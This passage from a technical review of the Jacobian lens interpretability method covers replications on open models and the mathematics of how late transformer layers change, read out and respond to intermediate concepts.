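J-lens vectors explain at most 10% more of the variance in whole hidden states than random directions do. Gurnee and colleagues also examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each hidden state with a small number of active features. Only a small fraction of these features aligned with the J-lens vectors. The rest were mostly features for syntax and other low-level bookkeeping.

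A readout can identify causally important concepts while describing only a small part of the state, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the state lacks the corresponding information.

### The dispute over next-token prediction

Lenses can also be compared on numerical faithfulness, which is how closely each readout matches the model's real next-token probabilities. In Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens does best at every depth and the Jacobian lens generally does worst. Gurnee and colleagues defend the Jacobian lens by arguing that the directions that best predict the next token are not the ones that best reveal or change the intermediate computation.

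The failed replication on GPT-2 mainly tested next-token prediction. Its author took the model's most likely next token for each of 60 prompts not used to build the lens, and recorded the median rank of these tokens in each readout. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the author counts one win for the Jacobian lens in 23 layers but calls it a rounding error. The ranks reported for that layer are practically tied, at 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

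A lens built from 150 text sequences gave essentially the same result as the first, which used 30. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence reduced the Jacobian lens's average median rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still performed worse than the comparison method at every layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out early tokens made no meaningful difference, so the best way to build a lens seems to depend on the model.

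The author used 64-bit arithmetic for the check that makes an arithmetic mistake unlikely, because GPT-2's late hidden states are so large that 32-bit rounding hides the small differences involved. *JLence* reports a similar problem in Gemma-2-9B. As the test change shrank from 0.1 to 0.001, the apparent error rose from 0.5% to 33% because of rounding, not an error in the Jacobian.

The replication also measured how much probability each readout at layer 9 gave to the tokens at the next five positions. This is a fairer test because the Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was 8 to 9 nats worse at every distance, so it gave the correct tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats at the first position to 7.3 at the fifth.

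Even so, a concept that the model might mention later may not be among the next five tokens. The lens's normalisation also makes its readout likely to be confident about other words, which a log-probability score penalises heavily. The result is evidence that the lens is poor at forecasting upcoming text, but it does not test whether the lens can find an intermediate concept, such as "spider" when the model is working out the answer "eight".

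Another experiment in the replication shows that a readout can score well on next-token rank by listing common tokens, whatever the state contains. When the replication's author set all but the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries to zero, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas. Correcting both lenses for a bias towards common tokens made their ranks much worse, but did not change which lens did better.

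The replication shows that applying averaged derivatives to a middle-layer state does not always predict the output better than applying the unembedding alone, and that the method's success on Claude does not necessarily extend to small models. It doesn't refute the claim about intermediate concepts, because none of its prompts had known ones. GPT-2 is also unusually favourable to the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues had already noted.

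Which lens better predicts the next token varies by model. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The Jacobian lens also matched more often through much of the middle of Gemma-2-9B, but the logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Next-token prediction therefore can't be used to determine which lens better reveals the content of a state.

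### Replications on Qwen and Gemma

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the recovery and swap tests on Qwen3.6-27B, and Nanda reports the results in the collection of commentaries. They built a lens from 25 prompts and wrote new test questions suited to the model. The multilingual and typo results replicated. The association test scored poorly, but the researchers still count it as a success because the scoring accepted only one word per prompt and other relevant words ranked highly. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which the researchers say could be because they made errors or because the model is less capable than Claude.

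The results on the two-step questions were more troubling. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, the model can combine the two without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping "France" would then change the answer without showing that "France" was an intermediate step. In Claude, the earlier effect of intermediate swaps is evidence against this explanation, but the Qwen test doesn't rule it out.

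*JLence*, one person's reproduction that has not been peer reviewed, tested four smaller models on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" just behind it. The logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. In the other three models, "Paris" was also among the Jacobian lens's top 100 words many layers before the logit lens showed it. Much of this test measures how early a lens shows the final answer, so it is weaker evidence that the lens reports internal content faithfully than a test that scores only the intermediate step, "France".

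Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the models gave, as it had in Claude. To check whether the swap affected only France, the project applied it to a question about Germany. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" stayed around 0.5%. In the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-9B, it reached 72%, so the swap had replaced European countries in general with China. The direction had a strong causal effect in Gemma, but the label "France" was too narrow.

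*JLence* disagrees most with the Claude results about which abilities depend on J-lens directions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a wide band of layers, Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. In Gemma-2-9B, *JLence* removed 40 directions that summarise the J-lens vectors and compared the effect with that of removing random directions.

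| Task in Gemma-2-9B | Fall after removing J-lens directions | Fall after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

The J-lens directions were hardly more important for reasoning than random ones. Unlike the Claude experiment, this test used the same 40 directions for every text. But a version that selected the active J-lens vectors separately for each text also failed to reproduce the Claude result in the smaller Qwen models.

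Swapping "Spanish" for "French" also had a broader effect than in Claude, changing both the language Gemma named and the language in which it continued the passage. *JLence* attributes these differences to model size, but the models also differ in training, and the project used simpler methods. The open-model results therefore support reading concepts from the lens more consistently than they support the separation found in Claude between reasoning that uses J-lens directions and processing that does not.

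## What the readout shows in the last layers

The recovery tests don't show what happens to an intermediate concept in the layers near the output. In these layers, the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity, and the hidden state has fewer ways to affect later tokens, and eventually none. Each change moves the readout towards the next token, even if the state still contains everything it did before.

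### Why the Jacobian approaches the identity

If $A_k$ is the Jacobian of one layer's update, the whole layer's Jacobian is $I + A_k$. With $m$ layers left, the product of these Jacobians is

$$J = (I + A_m)\cdots(I + A_2)(I + A_1).$$

For two layers, this multiplies out to $I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If no $A_k$ has a norm above $a$, the three terms after $I$ have norms of at most $a$, $a$ and $a^2$, so $J$ differs from the identity by at most $2a + a^2 = (1+a)^2 - 1$. For $m$ layers, the same expansion gives

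$$\lVert J - I \rVert \le (1+a)^m - 1.$$

This is the worst case, in which all the updates push a vector in the same direction. If each update is instead at right angles to the original vector and all earlier updates, the total change is only $\sqrt{(1+a^2)^m - 1}$. The table gives both figures for $a = 0.1$ and a vector of length 1.

| Layers left | Largest possible change | Change if every update points in a new direction |
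|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 5.73 | 0.47 |

The product describes a state's effect on the final state at its own position. This holds even with attention, because information that leaves a position only moves forward through the text and can't return. Averaging over texts doesn't weaken the bound, because if every matrix in an average is within 0.21 of the identity, so is the average.

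Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens favours directions that grow from layer to layer, but note that this preference may be weak near the output, where few layers remain. A direction that grows by 10% per layer is 6.7 times as strong after 20 layers but only 1.21 times as strong after two. If the Jacobian is close to the identity, it scales all directions almost equally, and the unembedding largely determines which words rank highly.

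### How small the last updates are

The argument holds only if $a$ is small, and the last layer of at least one model doesn't meet that condition. *MicroLens* compares a word's unembedding row $u_w$, which the logit lens uses, with its J-lens vector $J^\top u_w$ in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. If $J$ were the identity, the cosine between them would be 1. Averaged over 203 words, it was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33.

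At layer 33, only one layer remains. A cosine of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of 38°, and turning a unit vector by that angle requires a change of at least $\sin 38° \approx 0.61$. A last layer with a norm of 0.1 could not do this by itself. Some of the change may come from the layer's effect on later positions, which the lens also averages, and some from noise in the estimated matrix. But the last layer's effect is clearly not negligible.

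The figure for layer 27 is less surprising, because a cosine of 0.51 requires a change of at least 0.86, and the seven remaining layers allow a change of up to 0.95 when $a = 0.1$. Much of the distance from the identity in Gemma's late layers could therefore come from the last layer.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two directions line up much earlier. Gurnee and colleagues report that the cosine climbs from near 0 to about 0.7 between roughly 38% and 58% of the model's depth, and approaches 1 in the last few layers. They also measured how strongly the next MLP responds to a J-lens vector, compared with random directions of the same length. The ratio was about 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them, and fell again near the output, which suggests that late MLPs respond less strongly to these directions. The ratio is only a rough guide to the size of $A_k$, because it is relative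 to random directions and the researchers fed each vector to the MLP without the rest of the hidden state.

### Choosing the target layer

Part of the difference between Gemma and Claude comes from the two lenses' different targets. The Claude lens takes derivatives of the state one layer before the end, so its matrix is the identity there. A Gemma lens with the same target would have a cosine of 1 at layer 33 by construction, instead of 0.79.

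The choice of target layer affects the lens at every depth. If the target is the final state, the last layer's Jacobian is a factor in the product for every earlier layer, so anything erratic in it affects all the matrices. Gurnee and colleagues found that moving the target back one layer, with mean averaging, made Sonnet 4.5's lens slightly better at finding intermediate concepts. The drawback is that the lens then applies the final normalisation and unembedding to a state that the model would first pass through another layer.

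*REVEAL* treats the target, the positions averaged over, and the averaging method as properties of each fitted lens. Anyone comparing late-layer results from two models needs to check the target, because a different target alone may make one lens reach the identity a layer earlier.

### Fewer routes to later tokens

In a prompt of 128 tokens, the Jacobian lens averages over 8,256 pairs of source and target positions. Only 128 of these pairs, or 1.6%, have the same source and target, so effects on later tokens can make up most of the average in the middle of the network if they point in similar directions.

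A hidden state can reach a later token only through the remaining attention layers. Attention could pick up its contents in 20 places when 20 layers remain, in two when two remain, and in none after the last layer.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a state contains one unit of "orange" and one unit of "edly". The "orange" direction raises the score of "orange" by 0.2 at the current position and by 0.02 at each of 60 later positions, for a total of 1.4. The "edly" direction raises the score of "edly" by 1 at the current position and has no later effect, so "orange" ranks first in the readout. If we remove the routes to later positions, "orange" drops to 0.2 and "edly" ranks first, although the state hasn't changed.

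Gurnee and colleagues built versions of the lens that separate these effects. The self-only version covers just the current position and blocks attention between positions, while the future-only version covers just later positions. On Sonnet 4.5, they found fairly consistent results across all versions. But Nanda attributed most of the full lens's advantage to later tokens, because the self-only version was only slightly better than the logit lens on the recovery tests.

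He adds that Gurnee and colleagues say the self-only version's readouts look better than the logit lens's in the earlier layers. Correcting for drifting coordinates may therefore matter more in practice than the scores suggest.

Both sources of advantage disappear by the last layers. The self-only matrix approaches the identity, so its readout approaches the logit lens. The future-only matrix approaches zero. Normalisation rescales even a tiny vector to the standard size, so this matrix's late readouts could be mostly noise.

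*MicroLens* finds a matching change when it adds directions to a state instead of reading them. The prompts contained five examples and ended in a line such as "Q: France" and then "A:". To make Gemma-3-4B give a different answer, the experiment added a word's direction at the last token, scaled to the length of the hidden state. Unembedding rows made the chosen word the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. J-lens vectors reached that level only at layers 22 to 30.

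The paper's explanation is that a J-lens vector represents what later layers usually turn into a word, and at the last token little computation remains to do this. Near the top of the network, the J-lens vector and the word's output direction converge, so adding one becomes much like adding the other. The earlier test on 19 models had more success at 53% of depth, but it ranked each word against only 1,500 candidates.

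### Layer statistics beyond 92% of depth

When Sonnet 4.5 copied "crookedly" while thinking about citrus fruits, the readout changed from "orange" to the next token, "edly", in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues also had the model copy the same sentence while working out $3^2 - 2$. At the same position, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", then switched to the next token again. The two instructions can be told apart from the middle layers' readouts but not from the last layers' top word.

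To see how general this is, the researchers calculated several statistics at 25 evenly spaced layers.

| Measure | In the workspace layers | Beyond about 92% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the word scores | High | Falls |
| How often the same top word persists across nearby positions | Peaks | Falls back towards chance |
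| Share of the hidden state's dimensions that J-lens vectors occupy | Most | Rises further |

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high if a few values lie far from the rest. In the workspace layers, a few words score well above the rest of the vocabulary. The top words stand out less in the last layers, though the softmax can still give one of them most of the probability. Persistence indicates whether a readout follows a topic or individual words. "Orange" can stay at the top of the readout while the model copies several tokens, but the next token usually changes at every position.

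The researchers found that the readouts of the Jacobian lens and the logit lens steadily converge between about 62% and 92% of depth, while the tuned lens mostly keeps showing the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three converge. The cosines between their vectors for the same word approach 1, and their top words almost always match.

Some of this would happen in any transformer. As Petrowitsch and colleagues note, the Jacobian is the identity at the last layer, so the Jacobian lens and the logit lens must agree there. The tuned lens has nothing to correct at the final state, because unembedding that state already gives the model's output. Any lens aimed at the final state must therefore match the model's next-token prediction there. If readouts show the next token, they can't stay the same across many positions. How early these changes begin is informative about a particular model,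 but the changes themselves don't show that intermediate concepts have left the state.

The boundary at 92% is also approximate. The 25 sampled layers are spaced evenly, about 4% of the full depth apart, so only two lie beyond 92%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

They also call their choice of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc". They drew it after looking at the statistics and give no principled definition to separate a workspace representation from an output one. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the workspace layers too. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category and name it, the lens's ranking of ten candidates matched the model's output ranking more and more closely towards the end of those layers.

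The early boundary has better support, because the researchers could measure the sharp switch between two countries at about 38% of depth without the lens. That experiment provides no such evidence for a boundary at 92%.

### Uneven gains in the final normalisation

The gains in the final normalisation can also make statistics calculated from J-lens vectors misleading. In Gemma-4-31B, these gains shrink some coordinates about 30 times more than others. An unfinished analysis of that model's base version looked for the directions at each layer that most influence the output. The first attempt used the unembedding and the averaged Jacobian but left out the gains. A handful of directions seemed to account for almost all the influence, but adding them to the hidden state barely changed what the model wrote.

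For example, suppose the final state has two coordinates with gains of 1 and 1/30, and the unembedding weights them equally. One direction moves the first coordinate by 1, and another moves the second by 10. The second direction looks ten times as influential if the gain is ignored, but once the gain is applied, it changes the word scores by only 0.33, compared with 1 for the first direction.

Including the gain restored the pattern that Gurnee and colleagues found when they compared the geometry of J-lens vectors across layers. The early, middle and late layers formed separate blocks, and the late block was very short. Leaving out just the eight most extreme coordinates had nearly the same effect.

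The ranked readout avoids this problem because it applies the full normalisation. Swaps, ablations and similarity measures may still have it, because the J-lens vectors of Gurnee and colleagues leave out the gain $\Gamma$ that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* includes. In the last layers, where $J$ is close to the identity, the vector for a word is then roughly $u_w$ instead of $\Gamma u_w$. For example, gains of 1 and 1/30 turn an unembedding row of $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0.033)$, and the cosine between the two rows is 0.73. Omitting a very uneven gain can therefore cause a large error even if the Jacobian is almost exact.

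Even with the gain included, the Gemma analysis found that much of the similarity among early layers came from directions that slightly raised the scores of a huge number of tokens, most of which never appeared in its text sample. Its author concluded that the early block was an artefact of how the analysis measured influence. That conclusion doesn't apply to the late block, but it is another reason not to treat such blocks as direct evidence of what a model is doing.

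### Content below the top of the list

A matrix close to the identity can't erase a concept from the hidden state. If $\lVert J - I \rVert \le \delta$ and $\delta$ is less than 1, then

$$\lVert Jh \rVert \ge (1 - \delta)\lVert h \rVert$$

for every vector $h$. With $\delta = 0.21$, no direction shrinks by more than 21%, and we could recover the original state exactly by inverting the matrix.

The unembedding need not lose the information either. It has more rows than the hidden state has entries, and Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens vectors typically span the whole space. When they do, the complete list of scores determines the state except for its overall size, which normalisation removes. A reader loses information by looking only at the top few words.

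Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and most of their scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 135 tokens will score above 3 by chance. If "orange" scores 6 in a middle layer, it will almost certainly rank first. If it scores 3 in a late layer, it will rank about 136th, although its score is still far above average. And if "edly" scores 10 in the same late layer, the softmax gives it about 1,100 times the probability of "orange".

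A concept can also be present without raising the score of its own word. In the middle layers, the Jacobian turns a concept's direction towards the unembedding row for its word. In the last layers, the Jacobian is close to the identity and hardly turns the direction at all. If the model still stores "orange" at right angles to the row for "orange" there, the word's score will be almost zero, however strong the concept is. A probe trained on labelled examples could still learn that direction.

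In Sonnet 4.5, an intermediate concept can still be present when the tuned lens ranks the eventual output first. "Mars", "big" and "nine", the intermediate concepts in three of the prompts, appear lower in the tuned lens's list at some layers, and the Jacobian lens ranks them first in the same part of the network.

*MicroLens* has similar examples from the Jacobian lens itself. In a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" ranked highly at the "Dallas" token from layer 6, but "Dallas" remained the top word until layer 28. At layer 4, words from antonym and translation tasks ranked only about 200th at their own tokens. Yet when the researchers replaced the whole hidden state at such a token with the state for another word, the model gave the new word's antonym or translation in 80% to 88% of cases at the best layer. So a word can rank low even when the hidden state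 at its token determines the answer, at least in the early and middle layers.

The paper suggests that averaging causes these poor ranks. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, as we would expect if the average keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts. But near the output, the Jacobians for the current position all approach the same matrix, so averaging shouldn't be the cause there. Competition from the next token and the lack of translation between formats are more likely causes in those layers.

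Some researchers now look below the top words in the readout. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies language-model agents that yield to their group's majority, and tests whether an agent's hidden state still contains the intermediate concept behind its original answer. It counts the concept as present if one of its words ranks in the top 100, which is at most 0.08% of the vocabulary. It then subtracts the rate for an unrelated control concept, because a longer list produces more chance matches. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study a model's uncertainty, instead takes its readout at two-thirds of each model's depth because the final layers mostly encode the output token.

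These results don't establish that "orange" survives in the last few layers. It is reasonable to assume by default that it does, because layers only add to the state, but a late layer could still cancel a concept to make room for the output.

Researchers could use the copying experiment to test this. Sonnet 4.5 copies the same sentence under both instructions, so the current and next tokens are identical, but one instruction has it think about citrus fruits and the other about arithmetic. Researchers could train a probe to tell the two cases apart from late hidden states, test it on new wordings of the instructions, and use randomly assigned labels as a control. If the probe succeeded where both readouts show only "edly", the ranked list would be omitting information that the state still contains. If it did no better than chance, the late layers would probably have removed that information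 or stored it in a form the probe couldn't read.

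## Why changing a late state often changes the answer less

Besides training a probe, researchers can test for a concept in a late hidden state by changing it and watching the answer. Such changes often do less in late layers than in the middle of the network, and it is tempting to conclude that the concept has gone. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Late layers add little to the hidden state.
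- Changing an intermediate concept in a late state has little effect on the answer.
- Changing a late state in any way has little effect on the answer.

The evidence is good for the claim about intermediate concepts and mixed on how much late layers add. The claim about any change at all is false.

### Late changes that matter

The score of token $w$ is $u_w^\top \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $z$ is the final state and $r(z)$ is the normalisation's divisor. Adding a small vector $\delta$ perpendicular to $z$ barely changes $r(z)$, so the score changes by about $u_w^\top \Gamma \delta / r(z)$. No later layer can weaken this change, so adding a large enough vector in the direction of $\Gamma u_w$ can make almost any token $w$ the answer.

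In the two-number model of France and Paris, changing the country after the lookup doesn't affect the answer, but changing the capital from 1 to −1 changes the answer to "Beijing". Both changes are the same size and happen at the same layer.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast in Claude. They wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. They used 63 items on which the model did both reliably.

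Ablating the J-lens vector for the implied concept between 75% and 92% of the model's depth made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or avoid naming it. Ablating the vector between 38% and 54% hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. An equally large change along the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect on avoidance. The late change therefore affected naming more than the early one did. The model seems to use the early copy of "France" to avoid the word and the late copy to say it.

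### A growing state turns less

A vector $\delta$ at right angles to a hidden state $h$ turns it by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Later layers work on a normalised copy of the state, so they respond to its direction and not its length. A change $\delta$ of fixed size turns a longer state less, so it affects those layers less once the state has grown. If $\delta$ has length 5 and is perpendicular to the state, it turns a state of length 10 by about 27 degrees and one of length 100 by about 3.

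We can get the same result from the Jacobian by differentiating $f(ch) = f(h)$, which holds for any positive $c$, with respect to $h$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}(ch) = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}(h).$$

If a state grows tenfold without turning, each update becomes a tenth as sensitive to a given change.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains why states tend to grow. Before training, every layer's update has about the same expected length, because normalisation gives every layer an input of the same size. If each update has length 1 and is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the state has length $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ updates. The next update then turns the state by 27 degrees when $n$ is 4, but by only 6 degrees when $n$ is 100. Training could offset this by making later updates longer, but most training methods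 include weight decay, which discourages this by penalising large weights.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, use this growth to explain why deep layers seem to do so little. If $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the state's entries at layer $\ell$, they show that the norm of the Jacobian through the whole network is at most

$$\prod_\ell \left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_\ell} + \frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2}\right),$$

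where $A$ and $B$ are constants. For example, let $A = 1$, $B = 0$ and $\sigma$ double at every layer, starting from 1. The product begins $2 \times 1.5 \times 1.25$ and never exceeds 4.8. All the layers after the tenth together raise it by only about 0.2%.

The proof assumes that states and weights are independent and normally distributed, which isn't true of real models. But Sun and colleagues also found that in LLaMA2-7B, the Jacobians of single layers, averaged over tokens, were closer to the identity matrix in deeper layers.

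However, growth can't explain everything. It weakens a change's effect on later layers, but not its direct effect on the output. If no later layer responds to it, a change of length 5 adds the same 5 to the final state whether it is made at layer 10 or layer 70. Growth also need not weaken a swap, because the size of a swap depends on how much of each concept the state contains. If the concept's component grows along with the rest of the state, the swap grows too.

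In some models, the hidden state's length also doesn't grow steadily. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer turns the hidden state in Pythia-410m, a small open model. Most middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees and hardly changed its length, while the last layer turned it by close to 90 degrees and changed its length a lot. An update can turn a state that far only if it is much longer than the state or cancels most of it.

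### Changes that come too late

Even a large change to a concept has no effect once the model has finished using it. The clearest evidence comes from the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", on which the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn in Claude Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues checked this order using vectors they built without the lens.

To replace 21 with another value $v$, they averaged the hidden states over many prompts in which the first sum was $v$, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21. They added this difference to the hidden state at a single layer. They compared the score of $2v + 7$, the answer that $v$ implies, with the score of 49. They replaced 42 and 49 in the same way.

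| Value replaced | Where the change flips the answer |
|---|---|
| 21 | Around 71% of depth |
| 42 | Around 79% of depth |
| 49 | Only in the last few layers |

Replacing 21 had no effect at later layers, where the state may well still have contained 21 but the model had already doubled it. It also had no effect at earlier layers, probably because the model had not yet computed the sum, so the averaged states did not differ in the relevant way. This is one expression in one model, and the depths are approximate, but it shows that a change to the answer itself can work best near the output.

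The researchers used swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that it performs a different calculation on each number. Swapping 21 for 63 made the model favour 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$. Swapping 42 for 63 made it favour 70, which is $63 + 7$.

Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the first addition happens outside the directions the lens can find. But these swaps covered only the upper half of the network, and the model may have finished using 4 and 17 in earlier layers.

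Two-step factual questions show the same order. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

Csordás and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the whole hidden state at one token with an average state from other problems, then measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. For an arithmetic question, replacing the state at any token mattered until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but the second half of the network again showed no sign of computation useful for the answer.

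However, they disagree with Gurnee and colleagues about whether models solve a problem one step at a time in successive layers. They gave each problem a "depth score", which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence. The score didn't rise with the number of steps in factual questions or with the difficulty of maths problems. They concluded that models don't build later steps on the results of earlier ones.

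The two findings may be compatible. The depth score counts only a layer's influence on later tokens, whereas the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at the last token before the answer. Steps that happen at a single token would hardly affect the score. Training may matter too, because small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained only on maths problems did use more layers for later steps. In either case, past some point, changing the inputs to a calculation no longer changes its result.

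### Fewer layers left to respond

A change in the middle of the network can affect the answer through every later layer. To find which layers pick up concepts, Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights of individual MLP neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder. They sorted the features into six equal groups by how closely each aligned with a small number of J-lens vectors. If this alignment made no difference, about 17% of neurons would match best with each group.

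For the weights that control what a neuron responds to, up to 42% of neurons matched best with the most closely aligned group, and 6% with the least aligned. This preference peaked in the early workspace layers, while the same preference in the weights that control what a neuron adds to the state peaked in the late ones. Late MLPs therefore seem to write these concepts more than they use them, so a late change affects fewer neurons.

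A late state also has fewer ways to affect later tokens. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at every token up to a chosen point and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Except for a few layers at the very top, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens. They recorded the largest effect across positions and prompts, not the average, so occasional strong effects should have shown up in their examples.

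When a layer was skipped at every token and the current prediction was included in the measurement, layers in the second half still had little influence on what other layers computed, but they now affected the output about as much as layers in the first half. Each layer in the second half seems to adjust the prediction fairly independently of the others.

### How much late layers add

Researchers often cite layer-removal experiments as evidence that late layers do little. Csordás and colleagues report that when Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, performance dropped little on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but considerably more on maths.

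Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining. Removing a layer after about the eighteenth usually changed the MMLU score little, and sometimes raised it. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises the state after each update instead of normalising each layer's input, late layers mattered more than early ones. They then trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised, and found the same contrast.

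They also measured the angle between the states at different layers, as a fraction of 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B, the angle fell below 0.2 after the eighteenth layer. But 0.2 is 36 degrees, so the later layers may still have been changing the state. In LLaMA2-13B, the angle approached zero over the final third of the network, which is much stronger evidence that those layers change little.

Removing one layer can also have a small effect because other layers do similar work. If ten layers each supply a tenth of a correction, removing one loses only a tenth of it. Liu and colleagues argue that most layers work like this, each making a noisy estimate, with the noise partly averaging out across layers. In support, they find that the part of a model's error that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. On this view, a single layer contributes little because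 the model has many layers, not because the layer is late.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses three criteria to estimate the point after which layers stop doing substantial new work. The first is where updates change from partly cancelling the state to strengthening it. The second is where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum. The third is where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. The table gives the results on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, as percentages of depth.

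| Model | Updates start strengthening the state | Divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 61% | 79% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 69% | 95% | 97% |

By the first criterion, about a third or more of the layers change little, but by the last, the logit lens doesn't roughly match the output until close to the end. Part of that delay may come from the logit lens's own errors, but the figures don't justify treating every layer after 60% as doing nothing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures based on the logit lens are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the divergence criterion gave layer 1 on one set of maths problems and layer 24 on another.

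They found that models used about the same share of their depth for easy language questions and competition maths. By contrast, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models settle on easy tokens, such as function words, in early layers and use later layers to predict content words, recall facts and reason. Both findings can be right, because an average over a whole task hides differences between its tokens.

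More recent experiments suggest that the problem persists but depends on how researchers train a model. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers, and found that layers in the deeper models were less useful and more redundant. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested much deeper models. Those with the usual normalisation stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single training run.

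Sun and colleagues proposed dividing each layer's normalised input by the square root of its layer number to limit the growth of the state. This lowered the training loss in their experiments. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found in its tests that the same change did not make models use their later layers more. Gradually adding layers during training did increase their use, and the later layers of those models still contributed features that the prediction needed.

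None of these experiments directly tests what happens when we change a concept in a late state. Removing a layer deletes that layer's update but keeps everything already in the state. A model could lose its last ten layers without harm because its state already contained the answer, and changing that answer in the state would then have a large effect on the output.

### Changes in confidence

Late layers can also do important work without changing the most likely word. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the logit lens's probabilities began to approach the final ones around the middle of the network. Around the same point, skipping a layer stopped affecting later tokens. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

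The final normalisation gives late layers a simple way to adjust confidence. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, with scores of 2 and 0, so the softmax gives the first a probability of 88%. A late layer then adds a vector that is at right angles to the state and doesn't change either score before normalisation. If this vector doubles the state's length, normalisation halves the scores to 1 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 73%, although it still ranks above the second.

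An experiment that records only whether the top answer changed would miss this effect, as would many multiple-choice tests, which check only whether the correct option ranks first. This may be one reason why removing late layers lowers MMLU scores so little. Maths scores are more sensitive because a model that writes out a solution has to get many tokens right in a row, and small errors in the probabilities can add up.

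### Repairs after an ablation

An ablation can also seem harmless because later layers make up for it. Suppose one layer raises the score of "Paris" from 0 to 1, and the next adds $\max(0, 1 - p)$, where $p$ is the score so far. Normally the next layer adds nothing. If we remove the first layer's contribution, the next layer adds the missing 1, so the measured effect is 0 even though the first layer normally supplies the whole score.

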